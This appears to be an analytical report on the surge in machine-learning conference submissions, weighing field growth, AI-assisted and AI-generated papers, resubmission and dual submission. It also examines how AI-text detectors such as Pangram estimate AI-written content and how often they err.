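A paper can also be correct and still not deserve a reviewer's time. The chairs of COLM, the Conference on Language Modeling, make this complaint in a post on what they call "theoryslop" and "slopterpretability", which seem to refer to low-value AI work in theory and in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. ICLR refers readers to that post when it remarks that current AI systems seem to have poor taste in research questions even when their results are correct. An author who verified every line would meet the NeurIPS chairs' objection but not this one, because checking a proof doesn't make the theorem interesting. Avasthi would presumably reply that a narrow result may be what someone in another laboratory needs.

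COLM is a small conference, and its reviewers may have caught most of this work. Klinger (2026), in *Conference Report*, gives 2,939 submissions and 856 acceptances for the 2026 meeting, and recalls seeing only one paper there that seemed to have slipped through review. That is one visitor's impression, but it is consistent with the chairs' complaint, because reviewers have to read a pointless paper to reject it.

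### The same effort for every paper

Arbuzov and colleagues argue that the main problem is "how review is built," not how many papers arrive. Conferences give about three full reviews to nearly every paper, regardless of quality. At two hours a review, each submission adds about six hours of expert work, whether a new student, a fast researcher or a coding agent produced it. Most of those hours go to papers that the conference then rejects.

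Arbuzov and colleagues add that this effort did not produce reliable decisions even before the recent rise. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, in 2014 and again in 2021, the second committee rejected about half of the papers the first had accepted. Both experiments came before ChatGPT, so AI-written papers cannot have caused the disagreement. They conclude that a cap on submissions would not fix the basic fault, and that conferences should save full reviews for papers whose outcome depends on them.

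Wei, Holt and colleagues (2026), in *The ML Community Must Build an AI-Augmented Peer-Review Ecosystem*, also blame the system, but for a different reason. They argue that the workload grows exponentially, while a process that relies on human experts can expand only linearly. They want LLMs to help reviewers check facts and spot inconsistencies. They also say that AI writing tools push submission numbers up further, so it is possible to blame the system and still think that AI adds to the problem.

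This explanation is better understood as a claim about why the rise in submissions causes so much trouble. It doesn't fully explain why submissions rose, because conferences gave every paper full reviews long before 2025, and a practice that stayed the same cannot by itself explain a sudden change.

### How the explanations combine

Leaving co-authorship aside, a conference's submissions equal the number of authors, times the new papers each one writes, times the number of conferences each paper is sent to. Growth of the field raises the number of authors. AI raises the number of papers per author, whether or not anyone checks them. Career pressure and unreliable reviewing raise the number of conferences per paper. If each of the three factors rose by 25%, submissions would nearly double (1.25 × 1.25 × 1.25 = 1.95), so a large rise can come from moderate increases in all three.

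The causes can also strengthen one another. In the simulation by Arbuzov and colleagues, a paper from the bottom half of submissions has a 5% chance of acceptance. Someone who can generate twenty such papers with almost no effort can therefore expect about one acceptance. (It might take more than twenty, since the worst AI papers presumably do worse than the bottom-half average.) This strategy was hardly worth attempting when each paper took months. Fast generation makes it practical, noisy reviewing lets some weak papers through, and a job market that counts conference papers gives people a reason to try it.

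ICLR's organisers favour a mixed explanation. They say that much of the growth came before capable AI, and that producing a paper has since become easier. They link the two through growing competition for jobs, which they argue puts pressure on newcomers and "many established researchers" alike to use AI to produce far more papers than the community can review. This seems more plausible than any single explanation, but it is harder to test because it fits almost any division of the growth between people and AI.

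Two of the explanations do conflict when applied to the same paper, because a submission cannot be both sound research that AI helped someone finish sooner and a manuscript that nobody checked. Both kinds certainly exist, so Avasthi and the NeurIPS chairs can each be right about some of the added papers. The important question is how many of the added papers are of each kind.

### What each explanation predicts

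The table lists what each explanation would predict if it were the main one. These predictions are inferences from the arguments above, and few proponents have stated them in this form.

| | The field has grown | AI speeds up researchers | Nobody checks AI papers | Review design is at fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Steady percentage growth since well before ChatGPT | A modest rise after ChatGPT, then a larger one with coding agents | A jump once AI could produce whole papers | Strain before ChatGPT, worse with any growth |
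| Authorship | More authors, many of them new | The same authors with more papers each, above all second-language writers | A small share of authors with many papers, often alone or with no qualified reviewer | No prediction |
| Text | AI text no more common in the added papers than in others | AI editing and translation in strong and weak papers alike | Mostly AI text, concentrated in the added papers | No prediction |
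| Quality | Slightly lower while newcomers learn | Level or better | Clearly lower | Unreliable decisions at any volume |
| Reviewer load | A shortage of experts that eases when growth slows | Rises with the number of papers, though their authors can review | Rises faster than the number of papers | Rises with the number of papers until conferences review differently |

The timing of the rise gives limited evidence about its cause. A rise in 2023 or 2024 could reflect researchers using ChatGPT to write papers, or the people and money that ChatGPT drew into the field. Chen and colleagues attribute the especially fast growth of those two years to the spread of LLMs, which could mean LLMs as a tool or as a subject to write about. Growth also sped up at some conferences before coding agents were common. Submissions to ICML rose 48% between 2023 and 2024, according to Wei and colleagues, and Kim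 and colleagues put the rise at ICLR 2025, whose papers were due in autumn 2024, at 59.8%. Automated research cannot explain much of either increase. A further acceleration during 2025 and 2026, when the agents spread, would be better evidence for automated research.

Counting distinct authors should separate the explanations more clearly. The number of authors should rise almost as fast as the number of papers if the field has simply grown, but much more slowly if AI is the main cause. The NeurIPS chairs treated several papers by the same lone author as grounds for extra scrutiny, and ICLR has seen possible cases of authors submitting slightly different versions of one paper, which LLM paraphrasing makes easier. Both patterns would be expected if AI makes papers easy to generate, and neither fits a researcher who has merely become faster. However, AI might let people with no training submit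 for the first time. An increase in new authors would then look like ordinary growth of the field even though AI had caused it.

Authors can start using LLMs without writing more papers, so the amount of AI text in submissions does little to explain the rise unless one knows which papers contain it. It would be more useful to compare the papers that would have existed anyway with the added ones. Nobody can tell which individual papers are which, so researchers have to use rough substitutes, such as comparing first-time authors with established ones.

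Optimists and pessimists about AI disagree most directly about the quality of the added papers. Avasthi's argument implies that these papers should be about as good as the others, while the NeurIPS and COLM chairs' arguments imply that they should be less correct or less interesting. A steady acceptance rate can't settle this, and a low acceptance rate for newcomers' papers may only mean that the newcomers are still learning.

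The disagreement about reviewer load is over what would happen if every unchecked AI paper disappeared tomorrow. Reviewing would largely recover if those papers are the main problem, but if the field's growth is the cause, the shortage of reviewers would last until today's newcomers had enough experience to review. Arbuzov and colleagues would expect reviewing hours to fall in proportion to the papers removed, but decisions on the remaining papers to be as unreliable as before.

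## How much of the rise comes from more authors and resubmitted papers

If the field's growth explains the rise, submissions should have been climbing before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and the number of authors should have climbed with them. Both are true for the years up to 2024. The evidence is much weaker for 2025 and 2026, when submissions grew fastest.

### Growth before and after ChatGPT

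NeurIPS papers are due in May, so the 2022 meeting was the last whose papers were submitted before ChatGPT's release. Synced's *Google, Stanford, & MIT Top NeurIPS 2020 Accepted Papers List* (2020) reports that submissions rose 38% from 2019 to 2020, which implies about 6,860 in 2019. *AI-Driven Review Systems* (2024) gives a figure of 10,411 for 2022, and submissions reached 15,671 in 2024. About 40% of the increase of roughly 8,800 submissions between 2019 and 2024 therefore came before ChatGPT was available.

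Growth sped up after ChatGPT's release, from an average of 15% a year before it to 23% a year over the next two years. If growth had stayed at 15%, NeurIPS would have received about 13,750 submissions in 2024, or 1,900 fewer than it did. That excess is only about a fifth of the five-year rise. But the 15% average depends heavily on the jump in 2020. Measured from 2020 instead, growth before ChatGPT averaged only 5% a year, and the excess is about 4,200 papers, nearly half of the rise. So at least half of the growth at NeurIPS between 2019 and 2024 can be explained without LLMs, and LLMs may not account for all of the rest.

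The other conferences have patchier records:

| Conference | Last growth rate before ChatGPT | First growth rate after | Following year |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | 14% (2022) | 19% (2023) | 27% (2024) |
| CVPR | 12% (2023) | 26% (2024) | – |
| AAAI | – | 12% (2024) | – |
| ICLR | 47% a year on average (2017–2023) | 49% (2024) | 60% (2025) |

Most of the counts behind these rates come from *AI-Driven Review Systems*. The ICLR average starts from the 489 submissions that *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) lists for 2017. Kim and colleagues reported the 60% rate.

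CVPR offers the clearest comparison, because authors submitted papers for its 2023 meeting about two weeks before ChatGPT came out and papers for its 2024 meeting a year later. The growth rate of its submissions doubled. At ICLR, the growth rate in the first year after ChatGPT was close to the earlier average, but that average is high partly because the conference was so small in 2017.

The sharpest break at ICLR came much later, in 2027. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) reports that the number of reviewed papers grew by 54% a year from 2023 to 2025. Continuing that trend gives about 17,200 reviewed papers for 2026 and 26,400 for 2027. The actual numbers were 18,791 and 40,458. ICLR 2026 was therefore only slightly above an already steep trend, while ICLR 2027, whose papers were due in September 2026, exceeded it by about 14,000.

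The 2027 figure also understates demand. It counts only papers with public ratings in early November, far fewer than the roughly 60,000 submissions people were reporting in October, and ICLR had limited how many papers each author could submit. Arbuzov and colleagues say they cannot tell why the jump happened. The usual arrival of new authors is an unlikely explanation, because it would have had to rise suddenly above its earlier trend.

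### Authors, papers and co-authors

A conference can receive more papers because more people write them or because each person writes more. Co-authorship makes the two hard to separate. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Behind the Paper Explosion*, deal with this by dividing each paper equally among its authors, so that each of four co-authors is credited with a quarter of a paper. The number of papers is then the product of two things, the number of distinct authors and the average credit per author:

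papers = authors × (papers each author appears on ÷ authors per paper)

They applied this to ICLR submissions, accepted or not, between the 2017 and 2025 meetings:

| | Change, 2017 to 2025 |
|---|---|
| Distinct authors | × 25.0 |
| Papers each author appears on | × 1.37 |
| Authors per paper | × 1.44 |
| Submissions | × 23.9 |

The average author's name was on 37% more papers, but the average paper had 44% more authors, so if each paper's credit is split among its authors, credit per author fell slightly. On this measure, the growing number of authors accounts for all of the growth in papers. However, the ICLR data end with papers from autumn 2024, before coding agents spread.

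The number of authors can rise without any increase in research if papers list more people. A laboratory might, for example, start listing the two students who ran its servers. Author lists were already growing before LLMs. The average number of authors on an accepted NeurIPS paper roughly tripled between 1987 and 2024, according to *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026).

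Li and colleagues avoided this problem by counting only first authors in their study of computer science papers on arXiv. Between 2022 and 2025, growth in the number of first authors accounted for 91% of the growth in papers, and an increase in papers per first author accounted for the other 9%. This study, with data through the end of 2025, is the best evidence that the author base kept expanding after ChatGPT.

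The overall average stayed flat because newcomers' low output offset a rise among continuing authors. About 156,000 people posted computer science papers to arXiv in 2021, and about 309,000 did in 2025. Two thirds of the 2025 authors had joined since 2021, and they averaged only a third of a paper each. The 68,081 people who posted in both years raised their average credit by 41%, from 0.70 to 0.99 of a paper. Multiplying the averages by the numbers of people suggests that these continuing authors supplied about a quarter of the net increase in papers.

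Avasthi's faster researchers are presumably among these continuing authors, as are any established researchers who send out work they have not checked. Some of the 41% has nothing to do with AI, since a student in 2021 might be supervising their own students by 2025. The gains were very uneven. Among authors who were in the top 5% for first-author papers in 2018–2020 and posted as first authors in both 2021 and 2025, average output rose by about a third, but the median stayed at two papers a year.

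About three quarters of the people who first posted a computer science paper to arXiv between 2010 and 2024 had published before. Over that period, the yearly number of newcomers from other fields grew about twentyfold, as did the number for whom Li and colleagues found no earlier publications. The number who had already published in computer science grew sevenfold. In 2024, about 26,000 newcomers had published only in other fields, 40% of them in the life sciences and medicine and 35% in engineering.

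This partly answers the objection that training researchers takes too long for new authors to explain a sudden rise. A biologist who already knows how to run a study could plausibly write a machine-learning paper within a year. But arXiv is an imperfect proxy for the conferences, because some of its growth comes from researchers who already published but only recently began posting preprints.

*The Current AI Conference Model is Unsustainable!* puts output in AI at more than 4.5 papers per faculty member a year, double the figure of a decade earlier. This fits with Li and colleagues' result if research groups have grown, because Chen and colleagues divide papers by the number of professors, while Li and colleagues divide them by the number of authors. For example, if a professor has three students who each write one paper a year, and takes on three more students who do the same, papers per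 professor double from three to six while papers per student stay at one.

Neither series covers the conferences in 2026. The closest substitute is a single count from AAAI 2026, which reported nearly 29,000 submissions from more than 75,000 distinct authors (AAAI, 2026). *We Survived! Program Chair Reflections from Running a Massive AAAI-26 Conference* (Jenkins and Taylor, 2026), written by the programme chairs, gives lower numbers, nearly 26,000 papers and around 70,000 authors, probably because the chairs counted at a later stage. Both counts give between 2.5 and 3 distinct authors per paper. If the average paper had five authors, close to the recent arXiv average, a typical author's name was on nearly two submissions. Without a matching author count for AAAI 2025, we can't tell whether that is more than before.

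About 20,000 of the AAAI submissions, more than two thirds, came from China. Biswas and colleagues counted about 15,000 initial submissions from all countries the year before. Even if all of those had come from China, China's submissions would have grown by about 5,000, out of a total increase of 14,000, and the real number must be much higher.

Holding AAAI in Singapore may have increased submissions by attracting Chinese authors who expected trouble getting an American visa. Jenkins and Taylor had worried that submissions would drop because the conference was meeting outside North America for the first time. China's large share of submissions is consistent with a growing field, and also with AI speeding up researchers, especially those who write in a second language.

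### What resubmission adds

Resubmissions make the total number of submissions much larger than the number of new papers. Suppose authors write 1,000 new papers, conferences accept a quarter of submissions in each round (NeurIPS accepted 24.5% in 2025), and authors resubmit 80% of rejected papers elsewhere after each round. Those 1,000 papers would eventually produce about 2,500 submissions.

| Round | Submitted | Accepted | Rejected | Sent again |
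|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,000 | 250 | 750 | 600 |
| Second | 600 | 150 | 450 | 360 |
| Third | 360 | 90 | 270 | 216 |
| Fourth | 216 | 54 | 162 | 130 |
| All later rounds | 324 | 81 | 243 | 194 |
| Total | 2,500 | 625 | 1,875 | 1,500 |

If conferences reject 75% of submissions and authors resubmit 80% of the rejected papers, each round is 60% as large as the one before (0.75 × 0.8). An initial 1,000 papers then lead to 1,000 ÷ (1 − 0.6), or 2,500 submissions, so the average paper goes through review 2.5 times. Conferences eventually accept 62.5% of the papers. If authors resubmitted only half of their rejected papers, the total would be 1,600 submissions, and if they resubmitted every rejected paper until it was accepted, the total would be 4,000.

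The example assumes that a resubmitted paper is as likely to be accepted as a new one, but it may be more likely. *An Open Review of OpenReview* (2020) looked at papers that had been online for more than three months before the ICLR deadline, which other conferences had probably rejected, and found that ICLR accepted them at a higher rate than other papers in each of four years. However, authors who post a paper early may also be more confident in it or better known.

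Resubmission makes total submissions grow only if authors resubmit a larger share of their rejected papers. If that share rose from 50% to 80%, submissions would increase by 56% even if the number of new papers stayed the same, but this could happen only once.

Resubmission also spreads the effect of a sudden increase in new papers over several conferences. Suppose submissions are steady, with 1,000 new papers and 1,500 returning ones each round, and the number of new papers then doubles permanently to 2,000. The next round has 3,500 submissions, a rise of 40%. The following three have 4,100, 4,460 and 4,676, and the total eventually approaches 5,000. A conference late in this sequence would still report growth, even though the number of new papers had stopped rising. Some of the growth in 2026 may therefore be a delayed effect of papers first written in 2025.

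There is little direct evidence on how many rejected papers are resubmitted. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026) points out that ICLR is the only one of the three largest machine-learning conferences to release all its submissions. Outsiders can therefore look for later versions of a paper ICLR rejected, but they usually cannot tell whether NeurIPS had already rejected a new ICLR submission. Nobody appears to have published a resubmission rate for all the main conferences in 2025 or 2026.

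Withdrawals are a rough proxy for resubmissions, since authors who withdraw can immediately submit elsewhere. Arbuzov and colleagues found that authors withdrew 20.9% of reviewed papers at ICLR in 2023, 21.5% in 2024 and 25.2% in 2025. By ICLR's count, authors withdrew 26% of valid submissions in 2026. The share rose far less than submissions did. If authors had suddenly begun moving papers between conferences much faster, it would probably have risen more.

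*Science Utopia?* (2026) used LLMs to simulate a research community over ten years. With a fixed population and no resubmission, the community produced 193 submissions in the tenth year. Population growth alone raised this to 364, and resubmission alone raised it to 489. With both, 61% of submissions were resubmissions, close to the 60% in the worked example.

The simulation compares a community that resubmits papers with one that never does. Researchers were resubmitting papers long before 2019, so this comparison doesn't show that resubmission matters more than growth in the number of authors for the recent rise.

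### One paper at two conferences at once

Some authors break the rule against having one paper under review in two places at once. *AAAI-26 Dual Submissions* (Wagstaff, Biswas et al., 2026) reports what the organisers of AAAI 2026 found when they searched for such cases. They compared AAAI's main-track papers with each other and with submissions to NeurIPS, ICLR, ACL Rolling Review and six other venues, concentrating on pairs of papers that shared at least one author.

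The search had three steps:

1. OpenReview, which runs the submission software, scored each pair by the similarity of its titles and abstracts. There were 98,846 pairs between AAAI and another venue and 17,170 within AAAI. Of these, 11,475 and 6,061 scored at least 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1.
2. GPT-5 read the full text of many of the pairs and rated their overlap from 0 to 5.
3. Three people read the worst pairs, and AAAI rejected a paper that was not an exact copy only if all three agreed.

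AAAI desk-rejected 141 papers. The overlapping paper was at NeurIPS in 57 cases and at ICLR in 18, and 36 of the rejected papers overlapped with another paper at AAAI itself. Some were exact copies. Others, which Wagstaff and colleagues call "obfuscated duplicates", described the same work in different words, often with identical results credited to differently named algorithms. In "alternative universe" pairs, the authors offered two slightly different solutions to one problem, tested both on the same data, and never compared them.

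The figure of 141 is certainly too low, because the organisers ran out of time and had the LLM read only 100 of the 5,721 most similar pairs between AAAI and NeurIPS. Within AAAI, the LLM gave a rating of 4 or 5 to 298 pairs, involving 545 papers. By the time the organisers were ready to warn the authors, 318 of those papers had been withdrawn or had failed the first round of review.

Wagstaff and colleagues think the true number of dual submissions is probably in the thousands, which may be right but goes beyond what they counted. Across all venues, the LLM rated about 5.5% of the pairs with similarity of at least 0.9 as a 4 or 5. Applying that rate to all 17,536 such pairs gives a little under 1,000, and people who checked the pairs with the top rating did not always agree that those pairs broke the rules. The total could reach several thousand only if the LLM missed most of the real cases.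 Wagstaff and colleagues suspect it missed many, since they rejected some papers that it had rated only 2.

Even 2,000 duplicates would explain less than a fifth of AAAI's growth, because the number of papers under review rose by roughly 11,000. Duplicates would also add to growth only if there were fewer of them in earlier years, for which the study has no count. The organisers believe that dual submission has grown enormously, probably with the help of generative AI. They base this on their experience of running the conference, but it is plausible because an LLM can reword a whole paper in seconds and hard-to-detect rewrites now outnumber exact copies.

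### Papers with no reviewer among the authors

Author counts don't distinguish professors from first-time submitters, but ICLR has published data that partly separate the two. After the 2026 meeting, the organisers compared each paper's authors with the final list of programme committee members and found that about 20% of submissions had no author on the list. ICLR attributes much of the rapid rise in submissions across machine-learning conferences, especially in the last year, to such papers.

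| Papers with no qualified reviewer, ICLR 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| Of all submissions | about 20% |
| Written by a single author | about 15% of these |
| Whose authors submitted several such papers | about 40% of these |
| Desk-rejected | a quarter of these |
| Acceptance rate after full review | about half that of papers with a committee member |

Twenty per cent of ICLR's 19,525 submissions is about 3,900 papers. Submissions to ICLR rose by about 7,900 that year, so even if there had been no such papers in 2025, they could explain only half of the rise. There were certainly some. If they made up 10% of submissions in 2025, their increase explains about a third of the growth, and if they already made up 20%, it explains a fifth. ICLR has not published the 2025 share. Most of the growth in 2026 therefore came from papers with at least one author on the programme committee, which is hard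 to square with the idea that outsiders caused the rise. (ICLR expected the numbers for 2027 to be much higher.)

ICLR says that many of these 3,900 papers "clearly do involve low-quality / AI-generated content", but it gives no count. The organisers also say that many were excellent. Based on the reported rates, ICLR probably accepted around 450 of them, or about one in nine.

The label also covers a varied group. Anyone who was not on the final committee list counts as having no qualification to review, and that presumably includes some experienced people who did not serve. ICLR itself mentions established interdisciplinary researchers whose publications are in venues that don't count towards qualifying. A hospital team that applies machine learning to X-rays could fall into this group even if its paper is sound.

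The low acceptance rate does little to distinguish newcomers' papers from AI-generated ones, because inexperienced authors choose weaker baselines, miss related work and write less persuasively with or without AI. They also break formatting and anonymity rules more often, which could explain some of the desk rejections. Still, a desk-rejection rate of a quarter is very high when ICLR desk-rejected only about 4% of valid submissions overall, even if its two counts of desk rejections don't quite match.

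The number of papers per author is more suggestive of LLM use. About 40% of the group, or roughly 1,560 papers, had authors who submitted more than one paper without a qualified reviewer. Newcomers to a field usually have one paper to submit, and an LLM makes it easier to produce several at once. But a company laboratory or a department new to machine learning could also submit three papers with the same supervisor on each. Only 15% of the group, about 590 papers, had a single author, so people working alone with a coding agent cannot be the typical case unless they add colleagues' names to their papers.

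Fewer than 0.2% of ICLR 2026 authors were on more than 20 submissions, and many of them had acceptance rates well below the average.

The group probably includes both newcomers' papers and AI-generated ones, but we can't tell from ICLR's figures how many there are of each. Someone with ICLR's old committee lists could work out the acceptance rate for papers without a committee member in 2019. If that was also half the usual rate, the low rate in 2026 would look like ordinary inexperience. If the group used to do nearly as well as everyone else and fell behind as it grew, that would be much stronger evidence of AI-generated papers.

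## How much of the submitted text is written by AI

Estimates of the share of recent papers that contain AI text range from about 1% to almost 90%, largely because some researchers count only papers that AI wrote from start to finish, while others count any paper in which an LLM reworded a paragraph. Researchers also use two methods. One estimates the share of AI text in a whole collection without identifying the papers that contain it. The other, which conferences use, scores each paper separately.

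### Estimating a share for a whole collection

LLMs use some words much more often than people do, so the frequency of those words in a collection of texts gives an estimate of how much of it LLMs wrote. Suppose people use "showcasing" in 1 sentence out of 1,000, and an LLM uses it in 21. If the word appears in 5 out of every 1,000 sentences in a collection, the LLM probably wrote about 20% of the collection's sentences (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 21 = 5).

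Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, applied this idea to the full vocabulary of 1.1 million preprints and journal articles from January 2020 to September 2024. They treated each collection as a mixture of human and AI sentences:

probability of a sentence = (1 − α) × P + α × Q

P is the probability of finding that combination of words in a human sentence, Q is the probability of finding it in an AI sentence, and α is the share of AI sentences. Liang and colleagues then chose the α that best fits all the sentences together, which is the one that maximizes the sum of the logarithms of the sentences' probabilities.

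They estimated P from papers written in 2020. For Q, they had an LLM outline human paragraphs and then write new ones from the outlines, which changed the wording but kept nearly the same content. They tested the method on mixtures made from 2022 papers, with α set between 0 and 25%, and every estimate was within 3.5 percentage points of the true value. Having an LLM proofread a paper raised the estimate by only about 1%, so α mostly reflects heavier rewriting and drafting.

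In computer science, α, the estimated share of sentences written by an LLM, reached 22.5% for abstracts and 19.6% for introductions in September 2024. In mathematics, the figures were 7.7% and 4.1%. The method gave 2.4% for computer science in November 2022, just before ChatGPT's release, which is a rough measure of its false positives. A figure of 22.5% could mean that an LLM wrote about a fifth of every abstract, or that it wrote all of about a fifth of the abstracts and none of the rest.

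AI text was only slightly more common among prolific authors. Abstracts by first authors with at least three preprints a year had an α of 22.9%, against 20.0% for those with fewer. If a small group of authors had produced most of the AI text, the gap should have been much wider. However, the data end before coding agents spread.

The method's weak point is Q, because different LLMs and prompts produce different wording. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) notes that two teams using this approach on computer science abstracts from early 2024 estimated 18% and 35%.

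Holzwarth and colleagues calculated a minimum for the share of biomedical abstracts edited by LLMs. In December 2025, 50% of abstracts contained the word "these", compared with 33% expected from the trend before ChatGPT. Even if every edited abstract contained the word, LLMs must have edited at least 25% of abstracts (the excess, 0.17, divided by the share expected to lack the word, 0.67). One word gives a low minimum because many edited abstracts do not contain it, so the researchers combined enough marker words that nearly every edited paper should contain at least one. By this measure, 77% of biomedical papers from 2025 showed signs of LLM help, and 89% of those from December.

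*How Much of the Scientific Literature Is Generated by AI?* (Nanyang Technological University, 2026) reports a much lower figure for the same field and year: Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector, found at least one AI-written passage in 12.4% of biomedical papers from 2025. The two studies used different samples, but most of this sixfold gap probably comes from differences in what they count. A paper in which an LLM smoothed out a few sentences could easily count toward the 77% but not the 12.4%.

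The 77% estimate is also based on the assumption that people would have kept their old vocabulary without LLMs. Some may have picked up words like "pivotal" from reading AI text, which would make the estimate too high. Holzwarth and colleagues think this effect is small, and note that over 70% of respondents in a publisher's survey in mid-2025 said they used LLMs to help them write.

In *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, Elazar and Antoniak (2026) ran a mixture method and Pangram on titles and abstracts from arXiv's computer science section. The table lists their results for 2025 alongside the other estimates.

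| Papers | Method | What it counts | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science abstracts, September 2024 | Mixture | Sentences | 22.5% |
| Computer science abstracts (except surveys and position papers), 2025 | Mixture | Abstracts | 18.9% |
| The same category, 2025 | Pangram | Abstracts | 23.3% |
| Biomedical papers, 2025 | Marker words | Papers with any LLM editing | 77% |
| Biomedical papers, 2025 | Pangram | Papers with at least one AI passage | 12.4% |

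Elazar and Antoniak's two methods give similar estimates for 2025 but different rates of growth in AI text. From 2023 to 2025, the mixture estimate tripled from 6.2%, while Pangram's rose almost ninefold from 2.7%. The 2025 mixture estimate is also lower than Liang and colleagues' estimate for September 2024, although LLM use is very unlikely to have fallen. Elazar and Antoniak based their mixture estimate on adjectives and corrected it for false positives. Comparisons within one study are therefore safer than comparisons between studies.

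### How Pangram scores a paper

Pangram divides a paper into windows, which are passages of about 250 to 350 words by default. A model trained on human and AI text estimates the probability that each window contains AI-generated text, and Pangram flags the window if that probability exceeds 0.75. The paper's score is the percentage of its windows that Pangram flags.

NeurIPS explains that a score of 100% means every part of the paper falls in a window that Pangram classifies as containing AI text. An author who wrote half of each paragraph without AI could, in principle, still get 100%.

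### The ICLR 2026 scan

Pangram's largest published scan of conference submissions covered all 19,490 ICLR papers available at the time. Some ICLR authors suspected that they had received AI-written reviews, and the AI researcher Graham Neubig offered to pay anyone who could scan the conference's papers and reviews. Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, answered within a day. *Major AI conference flooded with peer reviews written fully by AI* (Pam, 2025) reposts a *Nature* news report on the scan.

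*Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) is the company's own account. Ordinary PDF-reading software often mishandled the papers' line numbers, images and tables, so Pangram used a text-recognition model instead. It also removed the formatting, because LLMs favour certain formats, which could have caused false positives.

| Pangram's result for ICLR 2026 | Share | Papers |
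|---|---|---|
| Fully AI-generated | 1% | 199 |
| More than half AI | 9% | about 1,750 |
| In between | about 29% | about 5,650 |
| Mostly human | 61% | about 11,900 |

The count of 199 comes from TechStory, a news site, which reports that "another 9%" were more than half AI. Emi writes of "several hundred" fully AI-generated papers and may include them in the 9%. The third row is the remainder. Emi's post does not give the cutoff for "mostly human", which must be well below half.

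Some fully AI-generated papers are missing from the count because ICLR had already rejected and removed them, but there cannot have been many. The scan missed only about 325 papers even by Paper Copilot's total of 19,814, which is larger than ICLR's own. If AI had written all 325, the fully AI-generated share would rise only to 2.6%.

Pangram also has a commercial interest in the result because it sells the detector, and it ends its post by urging conferences and publishers to adopt AI detection. However, the company put its results for individual papers online, so authors and reviewers can check them against the papers.

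ICLR used detectors to select papers for area chairs to examine, and acted against a paper only if the chairs found concrete evidence such as false claims or nonexistent references. Its rules allowed authors to draft with LLMs if they disclosed it, so a high detector score was not in itself evidence of misconduct.

### How often Pangram is wrong

The 199 papers would mean little if Pangram often mistook human writing for AI. Suppose a conference scans 20,000 papers, all of which people wrote themselves:

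| False-positive rate | Papers wrongly flagged | Compared with the 199 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 200 | All of them |
| 0.1% | 20 | A tenth |
| 0.02% | 4 | 2% |
| 0.001% | 0.2 | Almost none |

If Pangram's false-positive rate were 1%, it could have flagged 199 papers at a conference where nobody used AI. If the rate were 0.1%, about 180 of the 199 flags would be correct.

Pangram's own estimates of its false positive rate are at the low end. Emi gives a rate of 1 in 100,000 for arXiv papers kept out of the detector's training data, and 1 in 10,000 for documents in general. Pangram also found no false positives among pre-2022 ICLR and NeurIPS papers, although some of those papers were in its training data.

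Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) report the best independent test of Pangram in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*. They gave it 5,000 abstracts that the journal PNAS had published between 2009 and 2018. Pangram classified 4,999 as fully human and one as fully AI-generated, a false-positive rate of 0.02% (95% confidence interval up to 0.11%). At that upper limit, it would wrongly flag 22 out of 20,000 papers, so the great majority of the 199 papers probably consist largely of AI text.

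Other independent tests also suggest a low false-positive rate, but they are often too small to be strong evidence. Elazar and Antoniak found no false positives among computer science papers from 2020 to 2022. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found none in 200 human texts of various kinds, but a detector with a false-positive rate of 1.5% would produce that result about one time in twenty. At a conference with 20,000 papers, the same detector would wrongly flag 300.

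These tests may somewhat overstate the detector's accuracy. The PNAS abstracts from the 2010s are polished and were written before anyone could imitate an LLM. A second-language author in 2025 who has read a lot of AI text might write more like an LLM. Errors could also cluster by author, in which case Pangram could flag most of a paper by someone whose style it misclassifies.

False positives are more common when a study counts partial AI use. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested Pangram on essays submitted before ChatGPT's release. Pangram rarely labelled them as AI, but its false-positive rate was much higher when labels for mixed human and AI text also counted as positives. The count of 199 fully AI-generated ICLR papers is therefore more reliable than the count of several thousand with intermediate scores.

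Counting every paper with at least one flagged window is riskier still. A nine-page paper might have 20 windows. If Pangram wrongly flagged 0.1% of human-written windows at random, about 2% of human-written papers would have at least one flag. If it wrongly flagged 1%, about 18% would.

A conference could reduce wrong flags by requiring two detectors to agree. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) tested this on 1.77 million web pages from before 2022, using Binoculars and an open version of Pangram. The two detectors flagged 5,278 pages in common, close to the 5,422 expected if their errors were independent. Two independent detectors with false-positive rates of 0.1% and 1% would both wrongly flag about one human-written paper in 100,000. But the shared flags covered 0.3% of the web pages, and if the errors were independent, at least one detector must have wrongly flagged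 more than 5% of the pages by itself. A low error rate on scientific abstracts may not carry over to other kinds of text.

Pangram misses AI text more often than it wrongly flags human text. Nakajima and Mizuno also had 23 LLM versions rewrite PNAS abstracts, and Pangram missed most of the rewrites by Muse-Glimmer, the newest model they tested. Detectors they trained on text from a company's earlier models usually caught over 85% of rewrites by its next one, but caught only 26.6% for GPT-5 and 3.8% for Muse-Glimmer, the two models whose vocabulary had changed most from their predecessors'.

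Training detectors on more LLMs did not make them fully reliable. Nakajima and Mizuno ran 23 detectors side by side, one for each LLM. Together, the detectors caught nearly all the AI text but wrongly flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. At that rate, a conference with 20,000 human papers would wrongly flag almost 2,400 of them. A single detector trained on all 23 LLMs wrongly flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts, but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

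Authors can also hide AI text. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) used software to disguise AI-written abstracts, a process known as humanising. Pangram missed between 13% and 20% of the abstracts before humanising and more than 96% afterwards. The count of 199 papers at ICLR is therefore closer to a minimum, because it leaves out most papers whose authors disguised the text. A fall in detector scores in a future year could also mean only that authors had switched to a model the detector didn't recognise.

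### The NeurIPS 2026 position papers

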